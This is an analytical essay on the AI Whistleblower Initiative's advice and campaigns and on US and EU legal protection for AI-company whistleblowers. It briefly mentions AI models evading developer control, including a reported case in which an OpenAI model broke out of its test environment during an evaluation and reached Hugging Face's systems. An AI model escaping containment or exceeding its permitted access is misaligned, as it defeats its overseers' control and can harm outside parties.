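### Why AIWI sends insiders to a lawyer first

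AIWI wants companies to build better internal channels, yet it advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern through one. To support this advice, it cites the SEC's 2021 annual report to Congress, according to which 75% of SEC award recipients first reported internally. In its January article, AIWI also states that people who report internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and attributes this figure to research by Kohn and colleagues. A month earlier, AIWI had put the figure at 95% and described the cases as documented by the SEC. It did not explain the difference.

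Even if the second figure is right, it doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier. Suppose 900 people report internally and 100 go straight to an authority, and one in ten of each group suffers retaliation. Internal reporters would account for 90 of the 100 retaliation cases, even though both routes were equally risky.

The two figures together don't show whether internal reporting is riskier. If 75% of all whistleblowers started internally and accounted for 90% of retaliation cases, their risk of retaliation would be three times that of the others. But the 75% describes people who won SEC awards, who may differ from whistleblowers in general. If 95% of all whistleblowers started internally and accounted for the same 90% of cases, internal reporting would be the safer route. Comparing the risks requires knowing how many people used each route, including those who never went to court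 or won an award.

AIWI has better reasons for its advice. In *Digital Realty*, the US Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, do not protect people who report only within their company and not to the SEC. Employers can also fire most US technology workers without cause, and an internal policy doesn't necessarily give workers rights they can enforce in court. A lawyer can tell them what legal protection they have before they identify themselves.

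AIWI's advice is compatible with the campaign, since most insiders will probably try the internal route anyway and would benefit from both a better channel and a lawyer. Still, a company could fairly complain that AIWI asks it to improve a channel while warning people about using it. The National Whistleblower Center, which backs the campaign, goes further and tells insiders generally to avoid internal channels. If many did, companies would lose early warnings that they could act on quickly. AIWI limits its advice to serious concerns, which leaves room for the everyday arguments about safety that OpenAI says it wants.

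### Where the companies stand

The middle column gives what the institute had found by early June 2026. AIWI's campaign page carries no date.

| Company | What it had published | Level 1 on AIWI's page |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General whistleblowing policy | Yes |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework only | No |
| Google DeepMind | Google's Code of Conduct | No |
| Meta | Code of Conduct and harassment policy | No |
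| xAI | No policy, only a statement that protections exist | No |
| Mistral | No policy, only a statement that one exists | No |

The "No" for Anthropic conflicts with AIWI's December 2025 article, which said that four of the six companies had yet to publish a policy and so counted Anthropic among the two that had. AIWI has probably not updated the page, since its text still describes OpenAI as the only exception. It might instead have decided that a partial policy falls short of Level 1.

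None of the six had reached Level 2. Meta told the institute that it was developing a way for employees to report catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework, anonymously if they wish.

AIWI has published its full evaluation of OpenAI's 2024 policy. In December 2025 it promised an in-depth evaluation of Anthropic's policy, and in January 2026 it promised a more thorough evaluation of OpenAI's new policy. Neither appears to have been published yet, so AIWI's only public judgement of OpenAI's current policy is preliminary, and it has not yet said how good it thinks Anthropic's policy is.

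## Campaigning for legal protection

A company can rewrite its whistleblowing policy at any time, so AIWI also campaigns for laws against retaliation. Most existing whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a dangerous AI system may still be legal.

Suppose an engineer works on the safety team of a frontier AI company in California. The company has begun using a new model internally, and she believes it could escape the company's control and do serious harm. No rule forbids the company from using it. She warns her manager, who disagrees, and she wonders whether the company could fire her if she keeps raising the concern.

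### Existing US law and *Digital Realty*

Most American law does not protect private employees who warn of a danger that breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects only government employees who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Federal protection for private employees is mostly tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York's is an exception.

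The engineer might try to invoke securities law by showing that her company had also misled investors about safety. She would then face the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law. The company fired him before he contacted the SEC, and he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act. That law defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Another clause seemed to cover some internal reports too, and the SEC had read it that way, but the court held unanimously that the definition applied and the act's protection against retaliation did not cover Somers.

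An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, does protect internal reports of fraud at publicly traded companies. But an employee has only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, compared with up to six years to sue under Dodd-Frank, and can't claim double back pay. An employee who gives the company the first chance to fix a problem, for example by telling only a manager, therefore has weaker protection than one who goes straight to the SEC.

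Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent case in which the gap could have mattered. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government.

### California's SB 53

California narrowed the gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer probably qualifies, but a colleague who maintains the servers and notices the same problem probably does not. The definition also excludes contractors and outside testers.

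A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

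- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's fear fits the last item, but she also needs reasonable grounds to expect harm on that scale. If she thought the model might seriously injure 20 people, this part of the law would not protect her.

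SB 53 also protects reports that a company has violated the law's own safety rules, which may help the engineer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses risks from internal use. If the engineer's company skipped a test that its framework requires, she could report the breach without showing that 50 people might die. The colleague who maintains the servers could report it too, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues overlook such reports when they write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. However, employees have fewer breaches to report if their company's framework is vague.

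SB 53 protects the engineer's warning to her manager, so she does not face the *Digital Realty* problem. She could also go to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. If the company fired her, she would have to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company would then have to present clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A court could grant her temporary relief while the case continued.

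In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees their rights. Koch co-wrote a commentary on the whistleblower provisions. AIWI does not claim to have drafted them, and it is not among the three sponsors named in a California State Assembly analysis.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

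The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect more people and let them report a wider range of dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill has no casualty threshold and would protect all current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

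Under the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, an engineer at an AI company could report concerns to a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress. An internal report alone would be enough to protect her. If the company retaliated, she could complain to the Labor Department, and if the department had not decided within 180 days, she could go to federal court. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay and damages. The company could not use a contract to make her give up these rights or take the dispute to arbitration first.

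AIWI worked with the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, on changes it wants made to the bill. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that a company could point to any cosmetic response in its defence. This somewhat overstates the burden, since the bill also protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation. But if the engineer is the first to notice the danger, her company hasn't yet failed to respond to anything. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would remove that problem.

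They also want the bill to stop companies from using contracts to discourage reports. As written, it prevents a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected report, but the company could still ask employees to sign one, and many would not know it was unenforceable. The SEC already treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself, and one of its cases in the 2024 fiscal year led to an $18 million penalty. SB 53 likewise bars frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting.

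Their toughest proposals would let the Labor Department fine companies up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation and would make deliberate retaliation a crime. Individual managers could face up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. The longer sentence would be available in many cases, since the bill is meant largely to protect such reports.

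The Senate bill and its House counterpart are both still pending, according to Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, *The Future of AI Regulation*. Senator Chuck Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation.

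*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version in October. No evidence has emerged that either chamber adopted the whistleblower amendment, so the engineer can't rely on it.

*Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft from June that includes whistleblower protections but would override certain state AI laws. Whether insiders would keep their existing protections under SB 53 depends on the final wording.

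AIWI and CARMA published their suggestions after both the original bill and the defence amendment had appeared, so the published suggestions did not shape either text. Congress has not visibly adopted any of them since.

### The EU Directive and the AI Office's channel

The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in the fields it lists. It covers contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. If someone suffers a disadvantage after reporting, the employer has to prove that it had a legitimate reason.

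The European Commission said this protection would cover reports about the AI Act from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement of the Act began that day but does not mention whistleblowers. Protection very probably began then too, since no postponement is known.

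The EU Whistleblower Directive would do little for an engineer employed in California, because it works through the national laws of EU member states. If she worked in Dublin, it would protect her only for reporting a breach. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules, so she would not need to identify a clear violation. But the AI Act's preamble excludes a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model used only for internal research could therefore fall outside the Act, leaving her with no breach to report. California may protect her better than the EU if she wants to report a danger from such a model.

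She could still write to the EU's AI Office, which opened a reporting channel in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose AI models. They can write anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and reports on any action within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

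Before August 2026, people who used the channel had to rely mainly on confidentiality. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports Koch's view that EU product safety rules might already protect some of them. He also noted that US regulators accept tips from abroad, though they can do little to protect the senders. Similarly, the EU could do little to protect an engineer in California who wrote to Brussels.

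AIWI claims a direct role in this channel. Its *Engagement and Advocacy* page describes the group as a "contributing stakeholder" that provided expertise while the AI Office was drafting its policy and communications. It adds that the channel's anonymous reporting, strict confidentiality and dedicated staff match AIWI's recommendations. No outside confirmation of that role has come to light, and Digital Watch quotes Koch only as an advocate. AIWI may well have advised the office, but the match is weak evidence of influence because the AI Office had an obvious model in the Directive, which already requires national authorities to protect confidentiality and assign staff to handle reports.

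### AIWI's best-practice guide

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) sets out what AIWI and CARMA think an AI whistleblower law should contain. The two organizations want it to protect people who warn of danger even if nobody has broken the law, as New York's does. They would accept SB 53's casualty threshold as a lower standard, but without its list of what a model must do for a danger to count, so that the law also covers dangers its drafters did not foresee.

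They would also protect "duty speech", which means anything people say as part of their job. Without an explicit rule, our engineer's employer could argue that her warning was ordinary work and not whistleblowing, because she is paid to find risks.

The federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, but outside evaluation organisations often test unreleased models under unpaid partnerships. Their staff would have no claim against the AI company if it punished them for making a report. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement.

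They point to the Labor Department's narrow reading of Sarbanes-Oxley. The department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries. Even with the proposed change, independent researchers who test public models without an agreement would remain unprotected.

Ganz and Koch favour SB 53's two-step test for the burden of proof. They would add a rule from another California law, SB 497, under which a dismissal or demotion within 90 days of a report counts as retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. This would help the engineer if her company acted against her within those 90 days, but after that she would have to rely on the ordinary test.

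Ganz and Koch also want the law to explicitly include lost equity in back pay, as it is not settled whether it counts. According to self-reported figures in the guide, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. On these figures, double back pay for one year would come to about $1.1 million with equity and about $480,000 to $620,000 without it.

Gitau and colleagues also want protection for foreign employees whose visas depend on their employer. An engineer on such a visa might have to leave the country before a court heard her case. They propose work permission and a halt to deportation for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending. They cite the POWER Act as a precedent, but it is also only a proposal.

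Finally, Ganz and Koch say that agencies receiving these reports need technical AI expertise, or ready access to it. Insiders in AIWI's survey doubted that the government would understand them. SB 53 lets the engineer report to the Attorney General, but doesn't require that office to have anyone who could assess her evidence.

### The trade-secret objection

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. This is a real risk, because an engineer might have to describe how her company trained a model, or hand over internal test results, to explain why the model is dangerous. She could be wrong about the danger. The agency she reports to could also leak what she sent, and a court can't make the information secret again once competitors have it.

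But these laws mainly protect reports to people who can keep them confidential. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General must leave trade secrets out of published summaries and "strongly consider" the risk to them before passing a report to other parts of government. Federal trade-secret law already gives immunity to people who confidentially tell the government or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law. That immunity requires a suspected violation, so it might not cover the engineer's warning about a lawful but dangerous model.

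The objection is stronger against the federal bill, because an employee could take a company's information to any member of Congress and the bill has no rules on how recipients must protect trade secrets. Congress could add safeguards like California's without reducing anyone's protection from retaliation. At least one company has supported a law of this kind. The California State Assembly's analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 as a whole.

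### Should the law protect going public?

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect the engineer if she went to the press. The right-to-warn signatories asked companies not to punish people who go public as a last resort. The EU Directive comes close to making this a legal right for people who report breaches of EU law. It protects public disclosure if an authority has not acted in time, if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if going to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

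AIWI has given two different answers on whether US law should protect public disclosure. In their guide, Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international best practice protects it in urgent or persistently neglected cases, but they do not recommend it, because it would be unprecedented in the US. In the same month, they joined Gitau and Sayidali in recommending it for the federal bill, under conditions much like the EU's and with an exception for classified information. Ganz and Koch do not explain the difference in either document.

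There is also more precedent than they suggest. Federal employees have some protection when they go public. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut security on flights. Extending this protection to private companies would still be a large step, and the trade-secret objection is strongest there.

The version for the federal bill would protect the engineer if she had already reported the danger and nobody had taken "adequate action" within a reasonable time. "Adequate" is as vague here as it was in the right-to-warn letter. If the bill became law, a court would at least settle what the word means, but the engineer would have to decide what to do without knowing the answer.

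### An office for AI whistleblowers

Protection from retaliation does not ensure that anyone competent will act on a report. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) propose a dedicated government office that would receive tips, investigate them, protect whistleblowers and pay them. They studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers had suffered retaliation, a range that reflects missing information. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

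The sample includes only well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, so it can't show how many people stay silent or what would persuade them to speak. It also provides little direct evidence on rewards, because only four of the 30 used a process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker rely instead on experiments and on the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. That programme received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and made awards to 47 people, which gives an idea of how much work such an office would face.

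The office Beri and Baker propose would also advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable grounds to report. This resembles Third Opinion, but a government office could be given the legal authority to hear confidential facts. Beri and Baker want the office to accompany a ban on retaliation, so it would supplement the laws AIWI supports.

Rewards would not help the engineer in the original example, because they come out of penalties and her company has broken no law. Even if it had violated SB 53, the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation. At the SEC's top rate she would receive $300,000, little more than half a year's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Beri and Baker recognise that penalties must outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law, and suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger share. Lawmakers would have to write stricter rules with larger penalties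 before such an office could offer her much of a reward.
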